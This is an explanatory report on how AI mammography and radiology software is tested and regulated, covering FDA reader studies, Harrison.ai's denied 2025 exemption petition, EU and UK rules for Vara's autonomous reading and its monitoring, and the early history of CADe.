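Suppose a radiologist using the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and reads 10,000 cases.

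| | Half the cases have cancer | 0.6% of the cases have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with cancer | 5,000 | 60 |
| Correct positive results | 4,500 | 54 |
| False positive results | 500 | 994 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 90% | 5% |
| Share of negative results that are right | 90% | 99.9% |

The radiologist is equally skilled in both columns. In the second, healthy women outnumber women with cancer by about 166 to one, so even a 10% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are cancers. A hospital that expected the 90% from a reader study to hold in a screening clinic would be badly wrong. The FDA says manufacturers can correct predictive values only by using a prevalence estimate from outside the study.

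Small changes in specificity matter a lot for the same reason. If MammoScreen's gains were the same for the 10,000 women in the right-hand column, radiologists would find about five more cancers and falsely recall about 209 fewer women.

It is less certain whether the gains would carry over to clinical practice. Enrichment can alter sensitivity and specificity by changing how people read, although it does not alter them arithmetically. Radiologists who realise that a study contains many cancers may become more suspicious than they would be at work, which the FDA calls context bias. They also know that no patient's care depends on their answers. The unaided radiologists in Therapixel's study found 70.6% of the cancers, well below the 86.9% sensitivity in the US screening benchmarks. The cases may have been harder, or the two figures may be based on different definitions of a missed cancer.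 Whatever the reason, software has more room to help readers who miss 29 cancers in 100 than readers who miss 13.

Difficult cases can also exaggerate the benefit if the software helps most with them. The FDA still encourages manufacturers to include them because they allow smaller studies and show how the software performs in important groups.

The sequential design can overstate the software's benefit. A radiologist who knows that the software's marks are coming may take less care over the unaided reading, or hold back from reporting a doubtful finding, and the later improvement is then attributed to the software. The second look also gives the radiologist more time with the image, which might help even without marks. One remedy is to leave some randomly chosen cases without software, and to tell the radiologist which ones only after the unaided reading.

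Reusing the same test images is also risky because developers who see detailed results can tune the next version to those images, deliberately or not, which raises its score without improving its performance on new patients. The FDA discourages reuse. If a manufacturer does it anyway, the agency wants a "firewall" that keeps the developers from seeing anything but summary results.

A trial in ordinary practice would avoid most of these problems, but the FDA does not require one before sale.

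### Monitoring after sale

In 2020 the FDA declined to require follow-up studies of CADe software once hospitals start using it, even though laboratory results may not hold in the clinic. It had seen no sign in nearly 20 years without such studies that they were needed. The FDA also rejected compulsory retraining, which it considered unnecessary because the label already has to describe user training. It turned down a proposal for a specific quality assurance routine for users because it thought this would duplicate existing rules on manufacturers' quality systems, and noted that hospitals could check performance in many different ways.

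The lack of warning signs is only as reassuring as the system for detecting them, which is largely MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problem reports. MAUDE depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), radiologists who disagree with a program's output rarely stop to do so. They write their own conclusion in the patient's report and move on. A program could therefore become steadily less accurate, perhaps after a hospital bought new scanners, without anyone filing a report with MAUDE. The college runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares software's performance across sites, and it wants the FDA to require manufacturers to join such a registry if the agency ever relaxes its review. The college has an interest in that recommendation, but a registry could reveal gradual changes that MAUDE would miss.

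### The 2021 proposal to drop review

On 15 January 2021, five days before a change of administration, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, proposed to exempt 83 types of class II device from 510(k) review. These included software for detection, diagnosis and triage, according to the American College of Radiology's *Outgoing Administration Releases RFI on FDA 510(k) Exemptions* (2021). The proposal grew out of temporary COVID-19 rules that had let companies modify some devices without a new review.

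HHS based its case entirely on the number of reports in MAUDE. For 50 of the device types, it considered only reports of deaths. One device type, which the proposal listed under the wrong name, qualified because it had no death reports, although MAUDE contained 52 reports of injuries and 13 of malfunctions.

The new administration withdrew the proposal on 16 April. The FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) says that HHS and the FDA found no evidence that HHS had even notified the FDA beforehand. It also explains that a shortage of reports does not establish safety, because users report only some problems and a device that few hospitals own will generate few reports however dangerous it is. The reports also contain little about effectiveness, since a device that gives inaccurate readings may lead a doctor to the wrong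 decision without anyone reporting it.

That last point also weakens the FDA's 2020 reasoning, which relied partly on the absence of reports. The two decisions are not contradictory, though, because in 2020 the agency still required review before sale. Radiology societies opposed the HHS proposal, and according to RAPS, so did most of the medical device and digital health companies that took a position.

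### Harrison.ai's petition

On 22 October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned for a narrower exemption from 510(k) clearance. The FDA (2025) listed the petition's conditions in a notice that December. A company that already had a 510(k) clearance for a CADe, CADx or combined product could sell later products of any of those three types without a new 510(k). For triage software, the earlier clearance would have to be for triage software too. The company would also need a plan for monitoring the product after sale, and would have to meet requirements on transparency and user training.

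All the existing special controls would have stayed in force. A manufacturer of new detection software would still have needed evidence that the software improved radiologists' performance, but the FDA would not have examined that evidence before the product went on sale. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should check the evidence and when.

By law, the exemption would have taken effect automatically if the FDA had not responded to the petition within 180 days. The agency denied the request on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before that deadline.

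Harrison.ai's underlying argument was about access. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company contrasts a radiologist in Sydney or London, who can use software that looks for a wide range of findings, with one in Chicago who cannot. It cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. It also argues that a chest X-ray taken at night in a rural area may wait a long time for a reading. The company wants American doctors to have systems that check for more than 100 findings at once, while its own nine US clearances cover 13 indications.

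These figures come from a company that stood to gain. The 510(k) route is still open. Carey counted at least 255 radiology AI clearances in 2025, and Imaging Technology News reported DeepHealth's clearance five months after the denial. But DeepHealth's program covers only four categories of finding. Harrison.ai reasonably argues that requiring separate proofs makes very broad software slow and expensive to bring to market, and that delay can harm patients, as bad products can.

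The petition's case for skipping review depended on three premises, and the FDA rejected all of them.

The FDA disagreed that one clearance shows a company is competent, because each new use can require different clinical expertise, data and reference standards. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) also argued that success with mammograms, for example, does not imply success with lung nodules or follow-up of brain cancer, because the patients, images and typical errors all differ.

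The FDA said that, over several years, it had put every application under one product code on hold. The agency took this as proof that even experienced companies submit inadequate tests, while Harrison.ai took it as a sign that the FDA's expectations should be reconsidered. The holds are consistent with either explanation. Harrison.ai's reading has some support from Innolitics, which advises manufacturers and wrote in its introduction to the 2022 guidance that the FDA's expectations for these studies still varied significantly in early 2024. Unclear expectations would justify clarifying them, but would not show that the products were ready for sale.

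The petition relied on the premise that radiologists readily notice changes that make the software unsafe. The FDA generally considers four factors before exempting a class II device, and one is whether users would detect a harmful change before it hurt anyone. A petitioner can instead show that changes would not materially increase the risk of injury or misdiagnosis. According to Carey, the agency replied that the true diagnosis may not be available until after the software has contributed to a mistake. The RSNA likewise warned that failures may be "silent", appearing as missed findings or delayed diagnoses instead of an obvious malfunction. Experiments in which researchers deliberately gave radiologists wrong advice test the premise more directly.

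The petition proposed monitoring after sale in place of review before it. Each manufacturer would have judged its product's risks and designed a monitoring plan in proportion to them. The FDA objected that it would have had no means of evaluating the individual plans. In addition, monitoring can reveal a fault only after the software has affected patients. The RSNA considered the existing infrastructure for monitoring AI devices underdeveloped, so removing review before sale would leave almost no independent check.

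The petitioners had argued that the FDA could grant the exemption, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. They pointed out that the agency had granted a partial exemption in 2018 and could make monitoring after sale a special control. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the FDA said it could not legally grant the petitioners' request. The law permits an exemption only if 510(k) review is unnecessary to assure safety and effectiveness, and the FDA had concluded that it was necessary.

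### Where the radiologists stood

Most of the more than 45 comments on the petition, including the RSNA's, opposed it. The American College of Radiology reported its members' worries but did not ask the FDA to reject the petition outright. It made ten recommendations in case the agency granted the petition with changes.

Several of the college's suggestions were meant to stop companies from seeking clearance for a simple product just to qualify for the exemption, then using the exemption to sell something much more complex. The college suggested that the earlier product should be of the same type and involve a comparable kind of imaging, so that clearance for chest X-ray software would not qualify chest CT software for the exemption. Clearance for a conventional, single-task program should not cover a general-purpose foundation model either, unless the model performed a similar single task.

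The college's members also worried about cost. If the FDA no longer checked a product before sale, hospitals and radiology practices would have to do more checking themselves, without being paid for it. Large hospitals might manage, but small practices would mostly have to trust the manufacturer. They would also have less information, since the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence when it clears a device but would not publish one for an exempt device. The college wanted a public replacement for these summaries.

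The college was closer to Harrison.ai on reader studies. It suggested that the FDA could consider relying on standalone accuracy, instead of proof that readers improve, if manufacturers could sell only to sites where users were qualified to interpret images unaided. Harrison.ai later endorsed a similar proposal, arguing that reader studies are expensive and that clinicians routinely verify the software's recommendations. But the radiologists in Therapixel's study were also qualified, and their performance still changed when they saw the software's output. Even qualified radiologists may not make better decisions with a given program, and a standalone test cannot show whether they do, because nobody in it makes a decision with the software's help.

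### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA suggested a predetermined change control plan as a way to achieve some of the petition's aims. In such a plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make to a product, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the risks.

A company that sells software for finding lung nodules might plan to retrain it on images from a new model of X-ray machine. The plan would specify the kind of data, the test and the minimum score. The company could release the retrained version without another application only if it met that score.

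Unlike the petition, this approach has the FDA review the plan, including the test, before the company makes the change. The agency does not have to trust a company's general competence or count on radiologists to spot a bad update. But the plan covers only changes the company foresaw, so a plan for retraining a nodule detector would not let the company add software for brain scans.

Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that the plans do not solve its main problem. They reduce the number of applications but not the amount of evidence needed for a product that covers many findings. The company also wanted the FDA to accept more data from other countries and to count faster reading as a clinical benefit. The agency already accepts foreign data if the manufacturer shows that they apply to American patients and practice, and Transpara's test set included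 examinations from seven EU countries.

The RSNA thought the plans were promising but too weak, because companies can choose whether to use them and mostly monitor themselves. A radiology department may run several companies' programs at once, and no company can see how they affect one another. The society asked the FDA to make the plans mandatory, to let radiologists report performance problems directly to the agency, and to require companies to keep old versions available. If a program started missing nodules after an update, a hospital could run both versions on the same images to find out whether the update caused the problem.

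## Software that replaces a reader in Europe and the United Kingdom

The FDA requires proof that detection software improves radiologists' reading, and software that works without a radiologist could never pass that test. European law sets a more general test, under which the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and does what it is intended to do, whether that is to help a radiologist or to replace one. Vara obtained a certificate under this test in October 2025 for software that counts as one of the two readers of a mammogram, and another in September 2026 for software that reports some mammograms alone.

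### How the EU classifies diagnostic software

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Under Rule 11, which covers software, a program that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Classification depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, and if two parts of the rule fit, the stricter one applies.

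Read literally, Rule 11 would put most cancer software in class III, because a missed cancer can kill. EU guidance puts software that analyses skin images for melanoma in that class, but Vara's autonomous reading is in class IIb. One possible defence of the lower class is that a missed cancer usually delays a woman's diagnosis rather than removing her only chance of one, since the screening programme will invite her again. But if the tumour grows fast, the delay may itself cause irreversible harm. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the medical imaging industry's trade association, calls the current interpretation of the rule "rife with ambiguities".

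Under Rule 11, a product's class also does not depend directly on whether a radiologist checks the result. Vara's earlier certificates followed the same class IIb route, according to The Next Web, so removing the radiologist from some examinations did not raise the product's class.

### What a notified body checks

Manufacturers certify most class I devices themselves. For class IIa and above, they need a notified body, which a national authority designates and the manufacturer pays. The notified body audits the company's quality system and examines technical files for its products. According to COCIR, a device's class determines how often the notified body samples those files and how often the manufacturer must report to the authorities.

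The clinical part of the file is the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer uses its own studies and the published literature to argue that the device works for its stated purpose and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The MDR generally requires a new clinical investigation only for class III devices and class IIb implants, so class IIb software can reach the market without one. Under the European Commission's software guidance, manufacturers should keep evaluating clinical performance and managing risks after certification, for as long as the product is in use.

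The European evidence is sometimes at least as strong as the American. Vara (2025) credits its second-reader certificate to PRAIM, a study of several hundred thousand women in ordinary German screening, whereas the FDA has cleared an updated mammography program based on stored images alone. But European requirements vary more between products, and outsiders see less of the evidence. The FDA publishes a summary for each device it clears, while the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III devices and implants. Vara has not said which notified body assessed its autonomous software.

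### From second reader to only reader

The certificate of 15 October 2025 lets Vara's software read mammograms independently, in screening or in the diagnosis of women with symptoms. It can also work as a reading aid and analyse mammograms from earlier screening rounds. The company presents it as a substitute for a radiologist whom clinics cannot hire. But it notes that in diagnostic work one radiologist commonly reads alone and a second human reading is often unaffordable, so the software adds a reading there instead of replacing a radiologist.

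The certificate that Vara announced on 2 September 2026 covers what the company calls autonomous triage, and only in organised screening of women without symptoms. The word "triage" is confusing here because Vara's software issues the final report on the examinations it clears, whereas American triage software only reorders the queue.

The two modes save radiologists different amounts of work. In ordinary double reading, 10,000 mammograms need 20,000 human readings before any arbitration. With software as the second reader, they need 10,000, plus any readings to resolve disagreements between the software and the radiologist. If autonomous software cleared half the mammograms, radiologists would make 5,000 readings if one of them read each remaining mammogram, or 10,000 if two did.

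Vara says that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, which sets an upper limit on the share that software could clear. Software could not safely clear close to that many, because some cancers look much like normal tissue. A higher cut-off score spares radiologists more work but leaves more mammograms with cancer unread. A radiologist can still catch a cancer that the software misses in second-reader mode, but in autonomous mode that cancer goes undetected until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening.

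### Returning a site to human reading

Vara attributes the certificate mainly to its monitoring system, ATMON. ATMON sets each site's cut-off score (its operating point), then tracks the health of the computer system, changes in X-ray equipment, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these measures move outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading everything.

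How well this protects women depends on how quickly each signal reveals a fault. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and normally finds six cancers per 1,000, or ten a month. Monthly counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the expected number. For a fall in detection to stand out by two standard deviations, the site must wait until the expected number of cancers reaches

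$$N = \frac{4}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the share of cancers that the site has stopped finding.

| Share of cancers no longer found | Expected cancers needed to notice | Time at one site | Cancers missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | about 7 weeks | 8 |
| 20% | 100 | 10 months | 20 |
| 10% | 400 | 3 years 4 months | 40 |

A collapse would therefore show up in the detection rate fairly soon, but a modest decline could go unnoticed for years. Pooling data from many sites helps if they all share the fault, but not if the fault is confined to one clinic's new X-ray machine. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, which at the same rate would contain about 1,500 cancers. If a bad update caused 10% of them to be missed across all sites, the drop would be noticeable after about eight days of screening, plus the time doctors need to confirm the diagnoses.

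Other changes can be detected sooner. If a site's software normally clears half of all mammograms and suddenly clears 60%, the change will be obvious after a week of 400 examinations. Monitoring this rate would catch many equipment problems, but not a program that had become worse at recognising one uncommon type of tumour, because such tumours are too rare to noticeably change the overall rate.

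Autonomous reading also removes some of the information used for monitoring. Vara says it has tracked every clinical case since 2019, but for most of that time radiologists were reading the same mammograms, and any disagreement with the software was a possible sign of a problem. Those disagreements disappear once nobody reads the examinations that the software clears. A programme could have radiologists check a random sample of them, but the sample would contain very few cancers. If three in every 10,000 cleared examinations contained a missed cancer, a sample of 500 would include an average of 0.15.

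### What PRAIM tested

Vara also cites PRAIM as support for the autonomous certificate. The study ran at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023, and Vara funded it, according to MedTech Dive. The Next Web objected that PRAIM tested double reading with AI support, in which radiologists still read the mammograms. Radiologists also chose when to use the software, so the groups were not randomised. The study found more cancers in the AI group, but this result reflects the combined work of radiologists and software.

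The criticism is fair, but PRAIM still has some relevance to autonomous reading. Researchers can estimate how many cancers the autonomous mode would have missed by counting those that radiologists found in mammograms the software rated normal. The estimate would probably be too low, because a radiologist who sees that the software rated a mammogram normal may look at it less carefully and also miss a cancer, which would then go uncounted until it appeared later. Radiologists may also read differently when only the harder mammograms are left. A trial in which radiologists did not read some women's mammograms would settle more than any reanalysis.

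### Earlier autonomous devices

Other branches of medicine reached this point earlier. IDx-DR, a retinal-image program that the FDA authorised in 2018, works in primary care and reports whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. Its developers tested it as clinics would use it, in a trial of about 900 people at primary care sites. The software identified about 87% of those with more than mild retinal disease and cleared about 90% of those without it.

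ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a class IIb CE certificate in 2022. It reports chest X-rays on which it finds no abnormality and leaves the others to radiologists. Oxipit introduces it in stages, starting with an audit of a hospital's past X-rays and a period in which radiologists check its reports.

| Device | What it reports alone | Who handles the rest | Authorisation | Usual alternative |
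|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Presence or absence of more than mild diabetic eye disease | An eye specialist examines people with a positive result | United States, 2018 | An eye examination, which many people with diabetes miss |
| ChestLink | Chest X-rays with no abnormality | Radiologists | EU, 2022 | One radiologist |
| Vara | Clearly normal screening mammograms | At least one radiologist | EU, 2026 | Two radiologists |

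The last column shows why IDx-DR is a weak precedent for mammography. Someone who would otherwise have had no eye examination can benefit from a program that misses 13% of serious cases. A woman in a European screening programme would normally have had two radiologists read her mammogram, so even a program that makes fewer errors could leave her worse off. ChestLink is a closer precedent, but its task is difficult for different reasons. It has to rule out many kinds of abnormality on a chest X-ray, while a mammography program has to find one disease that is present in fewer than one woman in 100 and often has faint early signs.

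### Permission to sell and permission to use

A CE certificate lets Vara offer autonomous reading throughout the EU, but whether a clinic may use it depends on national rules. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt it immediately.

German radiation protection law does not allow doctors to X-ray healthy people to look for disease unless a federal ordinance permits it and sets the conditions. Breast screening has such an ordinance. The Federal Joint Committee, in which doctors, hospitals and health insurers decide what public insurance covers, sets the detailed rules for the programme. Those rules require two doctors to read every mammogram independently.

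Under that requirement, software can assist the two doctors, as it did in PRAIM, but cannot replace either of them. The second-reader certificate therefore does not reduce the number of doctors who must read each mammogram in the German programme. Autonomous reading would breach the rule because neither doctor would see the mammogram. More than half of the programme already runs on Vara's software, according to MedTech Dive, so the company's newest function cannot be used in its largest market until the rules change.

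EU radiation law (Directive 2013/59/Euratom) also gives a practitioner clinical responsibility for each medical exposure, including the evaluation of its outcome. A country could argue that a radiologist who supervises the whole service carries that responsibility without looking at every image, but it could equally conclude that nobody has evaluated an image that only software has read.

These rules predate the product. Vara argues that guideline writers now have certified autonomous software for breast screening to consider for the first time. But a certificate shows only that the benefits outweigh the risks for the manufacturer's stated purpose. A screening programme must also decide whether autonomous reading is better than the double reading it already provides.

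### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties to those in the MDR. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. The high-risk category includes nearly all software that interprets medical images.

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and stop it. They must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too heavily on the system, which Article 14 calls automation bias.

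Vara presents ATMON as the way to meet this duty. Vara says the Act requires a human to stay "on the loop", which means supervising a system without approving each decision. A person "in the loop" would review every result before it took effect.

Article 14 gives the company some support. Under it, oversight should be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and its context of use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the article generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for medical images. If the Act required a person to check every high-risk output, the rule for biometric identification would be largely unnecessary.

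The power to override is harder to reconcile with autonomous reading. If the software wrongly clears a woman's mammogram, no radiologist knows there is anything to reverse. Staff can stop the software at their site, but this helps later patients more than her. Vara could reply that the screening programme decides which mammograms to give the software and can withhold any of them. That is a real power, but staff would be using it before seeing the image.

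Automation bias also remains a risk when software replaces the reader. Staff who watch the monitoring screens may come to trust a row of normal readings, particularly if ATMON is supposed to hand control back by itself. Software that supervises other software is a useful safety measure, but it does not provide human oversight.

On balance, monitoring could satisfy Article 14 if a named, trained person saw the signals and had the authority to suspend autonomous reading without waiting for an automatic alarm. An automatic switch alone would probably not be enough. No authority has yet had to decide this, because the duty does not apply to medical devices until 2028.

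### The AI Act's new timetable

These obligations were due to start for medical devices in August 2027. The EU moved the date to 2 August 2028 in an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Taylor Wessing attributes the delay to missing technical standards, guidance and arrangements for assessing products.

A manufacturer that has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to make major design changes before the deadline or put them off. Vara's autonomous software could qualify for the exemption.

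Device makers wanted more than a delay. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, argued for putting the AI requirements into the MDR so that manufacturers would not face overlapping obligations, and the European Parliament supported a version of this. The AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products under Section A, while most of them apply to products under Section B only through the product's own legislation. The final compromise moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A, but it allows the Commission to set aside particular AI Act requirements where the MDR already imposes an equivalent.

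### The pending revision of the MDR

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of the MDR. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, said the proposal would give the MDR precedence and effectively move the AI requirements into one of its annexes (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that notified bodies already specialise in medical devices and should handle the AI requirements as part of their normal assessment. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed the Parliament's earlier version of the move. The group, which campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, warned that devices would still be labelled "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give the label its meaning. Reproducing those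 obligations in the MDR would depend on later legislation and standards, with no guarantee of their timing or scope.

Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, expected less effect on manufacturers. It said that a single assessment would cover both laws in either case, and that the requirements would be the same whether they applied directly or through the MDR. It worried that notified bodies might need a new official designation under the AI Act, which could cause delays.

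Team-NB is right only if the move leaves the requirements unchanged. For autonomous reading, a small change in wording could matter a great deal. Article 14 leaves open whether monitoring the whole system is enough or a clinician must be able to review each case. A new oversight clause in the MDR could settle that question either way.

The revision would also rewrite Rule 11. Under the Commission's text, which COCIR reproduces, software that only "informs" clinicians about a critical or serious condition would be in class IIa, and software that "drives" their decisions in a critical situation would be in class IIb. COCIR objects that the two words overlap and that manufacturers could choose the one that gave them the lower class. Autonomous software fits neither description well, because there is no clinician to inform or drive. It would presumably fall under the proposal's general categories,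 in class III if early breast cancer counts as a critical situation and in class IIb if it counts as a serious one.

COCIR would base the software's class on whether a health professional oversees the result. That suits radiology better, since software whose marks a radiologist checks would be in a lower class than software whose reports no one checks. But COCIR lists a professional following the software's performance over time as a possible sign of oversight. If such monitoring were enough, autonomous mammography software could drop from class IIb to class IIa because of the same monitoring that helped it get certified.

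The proposal would also let manufacturers agree future software changes with their notified bodies in advance, much as the FDA allows. Al-Faruque quotes a Commission official, Nada Alkhayat, as saying that the AI Act inspired this part of the proposal.

The Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal but made some changes. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from such checks. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final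 text.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the UK under two sets of rules. In Northern Ireland it applies the EU's MDR, as a UK government memorandum explains. In Great Britain it applies domestic regulations from 2002, which derive from older EU law. Manufacturers can obtain the British UKCA mark, but Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices under transitional arrangements, so manufacturers can use a European certificate to sell there too.

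The older British rules put much diagnostic software in class I, where manufacturers certify it themselves. The MHRA has planned to move riskier software into higher classes, while the European Commission wants to keep software with little effect on patients out of classes that are too high. The government memorandum says the European proposals would broadly bring EU law closer to British policy. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) says significant reforms to the British system are under way.

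As in Germany, permission to sell software does not change how a screening programme reads mammograms. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on such changes, and it has treated AI reading as a subject for research rather than routine use. In 2021 researchers at the University of Warwick reviewed the evidence for the committee. In the three large studies that compared software with radiologists' original decisions, 34 of 36 programs were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists reaching a joint decision. Newer programs do much better than these early ones. The committee's other concern is less dated. Accuracy on stored images does not show what happens to women when a programme changes how it reads mammograms.

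In February 2025, the UK government announced EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), a trial of AI for reading mammograms. It has £11 million in public funding and is to involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, with five AI products. The government said the aim was to let one specialist do a job that now takes two. A good result would support using software as a second reader, but it would not show that screening programmes could safely leave some mammograms without any human reader.

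EDITH could measure the effect of AI reading in general fairly precisely, but the effect of any single product much less precisely. Suppose three women in every 1,000 develop an interval cancer before their next invitation, and the trial compares two groups of 350,000. Each group would have about 1,050 interval cancers, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 9% between them. If the women were divided equally among the five products, each comparison would involve about 210 interval cancers per group, and the software would have to change the rate by roughly 20% for the effect to stand out from chance.

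England invites women for breast screening every three years, so interval cancers cannot be fully counted until three years after the last participant's mammogram, in 2028 at the earliest.

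## What happened when radiologists used the first detection software

ImageChecker went on sale in the United States in 1998 without a trial on the scale of EDITH. Within ten years, radiologists were using detection software (CADe) on most American screening mammograms. The large studies of whether it helped came out while it was spreading or afterwards, and the products they tested are now obsolete.

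### How the early software worked

The developers of early CADe chose which signs of cancer the software should look for and wrote rules for finding them. One set of rules was for finding clusters of tiny bright spots, which might be calcium specks. Another was for finding dense areas with lines radiating from them, a common appearance of tumours. Developers of today's deep-learning programs instead train them on large numbers of mammograms with known outcomes, and the training determines which patterns the programs treat as signs of cancer.

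A lot of harmless tissue also fits rules like these. Developers accepted many false marks because radiologists could dismiss them but got no help with a cancer the software left unmarked. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test on the earlier mammograms of 31 women who later had interval cancers, mixed with those of 89 women without cancer. The software marked 16 of the 31 cancers and also marked 73 of the 89 cancer-free mammograms. When 19 radiologists used it, they identified the cancer in 42% of readings, compared with 32% without it, and their false recalls rose from 17% to 24%. In a screening programme, that rise would mean about 70 more false recalls for every 1,000 women.

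Useful marks were extremely rare in ordinary screening. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, considered the most optimistic estimate, that the software raised cancer detection by 20%. Even then, it would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who read 2,000 mammograms a year would see two useful marks in that time.

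### Payment before proof

In December 2000 Congress told Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to pay extra for mammograms analysed by software. Only ImageChecker qualified at the time, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. The American College of Radiology objected that the law tied screening to technology that had not been scientifically proven to detect more cancers.

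The Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001) set the supplement at $15, on top of a limit of $69.23 for an ordinary screening mammogram. That was a substantial increase for clinics that said they were losing money on every mammogram. Manufacturers had lobbied for the payment, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*, a news report on research by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. Congress had closed its technology assessment office in 1995, so it had no independent body to assess the medical evidence.

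Radiologists used CADe on fewer than 5% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms in 2001 and on 74% in 2008. Lehman and colleagues later estimated that it cost American insurers more than $400 million a year. Clinics had a reason to buy the software even if it didn't improve anyone's reading, because insurers paid for its use either way.

### The first American results

In April 2007, Fenton's team published a study of 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using ImageChecker during that time, and the researchers compared those facilities' results before and after.

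The seven facilities' recall rate rose from 10.1% before the software to 13.2% after, and biopsies increased by about a fifth. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened after the software was introduced had cancer, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that false alarms increased, but only weak evidence about whether the software helped radiologists find cancer.

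The share of cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, also rose, from 28% to 37%. This form often shows up as calcium specks, which the software was good at marking. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, considered the rise a benefit because most such cancers would eventually become invasive. Fenton replied that many might grow too slowly to ever cause trouble, or that ordinary screening would catch them in time. Ridley reported both views in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (2007).

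### One reader with software against two readers

The CADET II trial, led by Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen, compared the software with a human second reader. It enrolled 31,057 women at three English screening centres in 2006 and 2007. For 28,723 of them, the centres had the same mammograms read both by two people without software and by one person with ImageChecker.

According to *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), double reading caught 199 of the 227 cancers in this group, and one reader with the software caught 198. Double reading recalled 3.4% of women, and one reader with the software recalled 3.9%, about five more per 1,000. Gilbert told AuntMinnie (2008) that programmes using the software should add arbitration to keep recalls down.

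The two arrangements found nearly the same number of cancers but disagreed on many of them. Screening detected all 227 cancers, so each arrangement must have found 28 or 29 that the other missed. With this much disagreement, a true difference of about 15 cancers in either direction could have produced a near-tie by chance. The trial makes a large disadvantage for the software unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

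CADET II also had no group in which one person read without software, so it cannot show how much ImageChecker contributed. According to AuntMinnie, double reading usually finds 4–14% more cancers than single reading. On that basis, an unaided reader would have found 175 to 191 of the 227 cancers, and the software would have added 7 to 23. An earlier British study of 6,111 women suggests a smaller contribution. Ridley's *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* reported that CADe raised a single reader's sensitivity by 1.3%, while a second human reader raised it by 8.2%.

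The English screening programme did not adopt the arrangement. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography*, calculated that dropping the second reader would save £1,176 per 1,000 women. Equipment, training and further tests for the extra women recalled would cost more than that, leaving a large screening unit worse off by £227 and a small one by £590. Larger units would have saved money if the software had raised the recall rate by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5.

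### The same radiologists with and without the software

Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 American radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, using CADe for about four-fifths of them. By then the software was newer and most users had more experience. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations in both cases. The only significant difference in detection was again in ductal carcinoma in situ, at 1.2 cases per 1,000 with the software and 0.9 without it.

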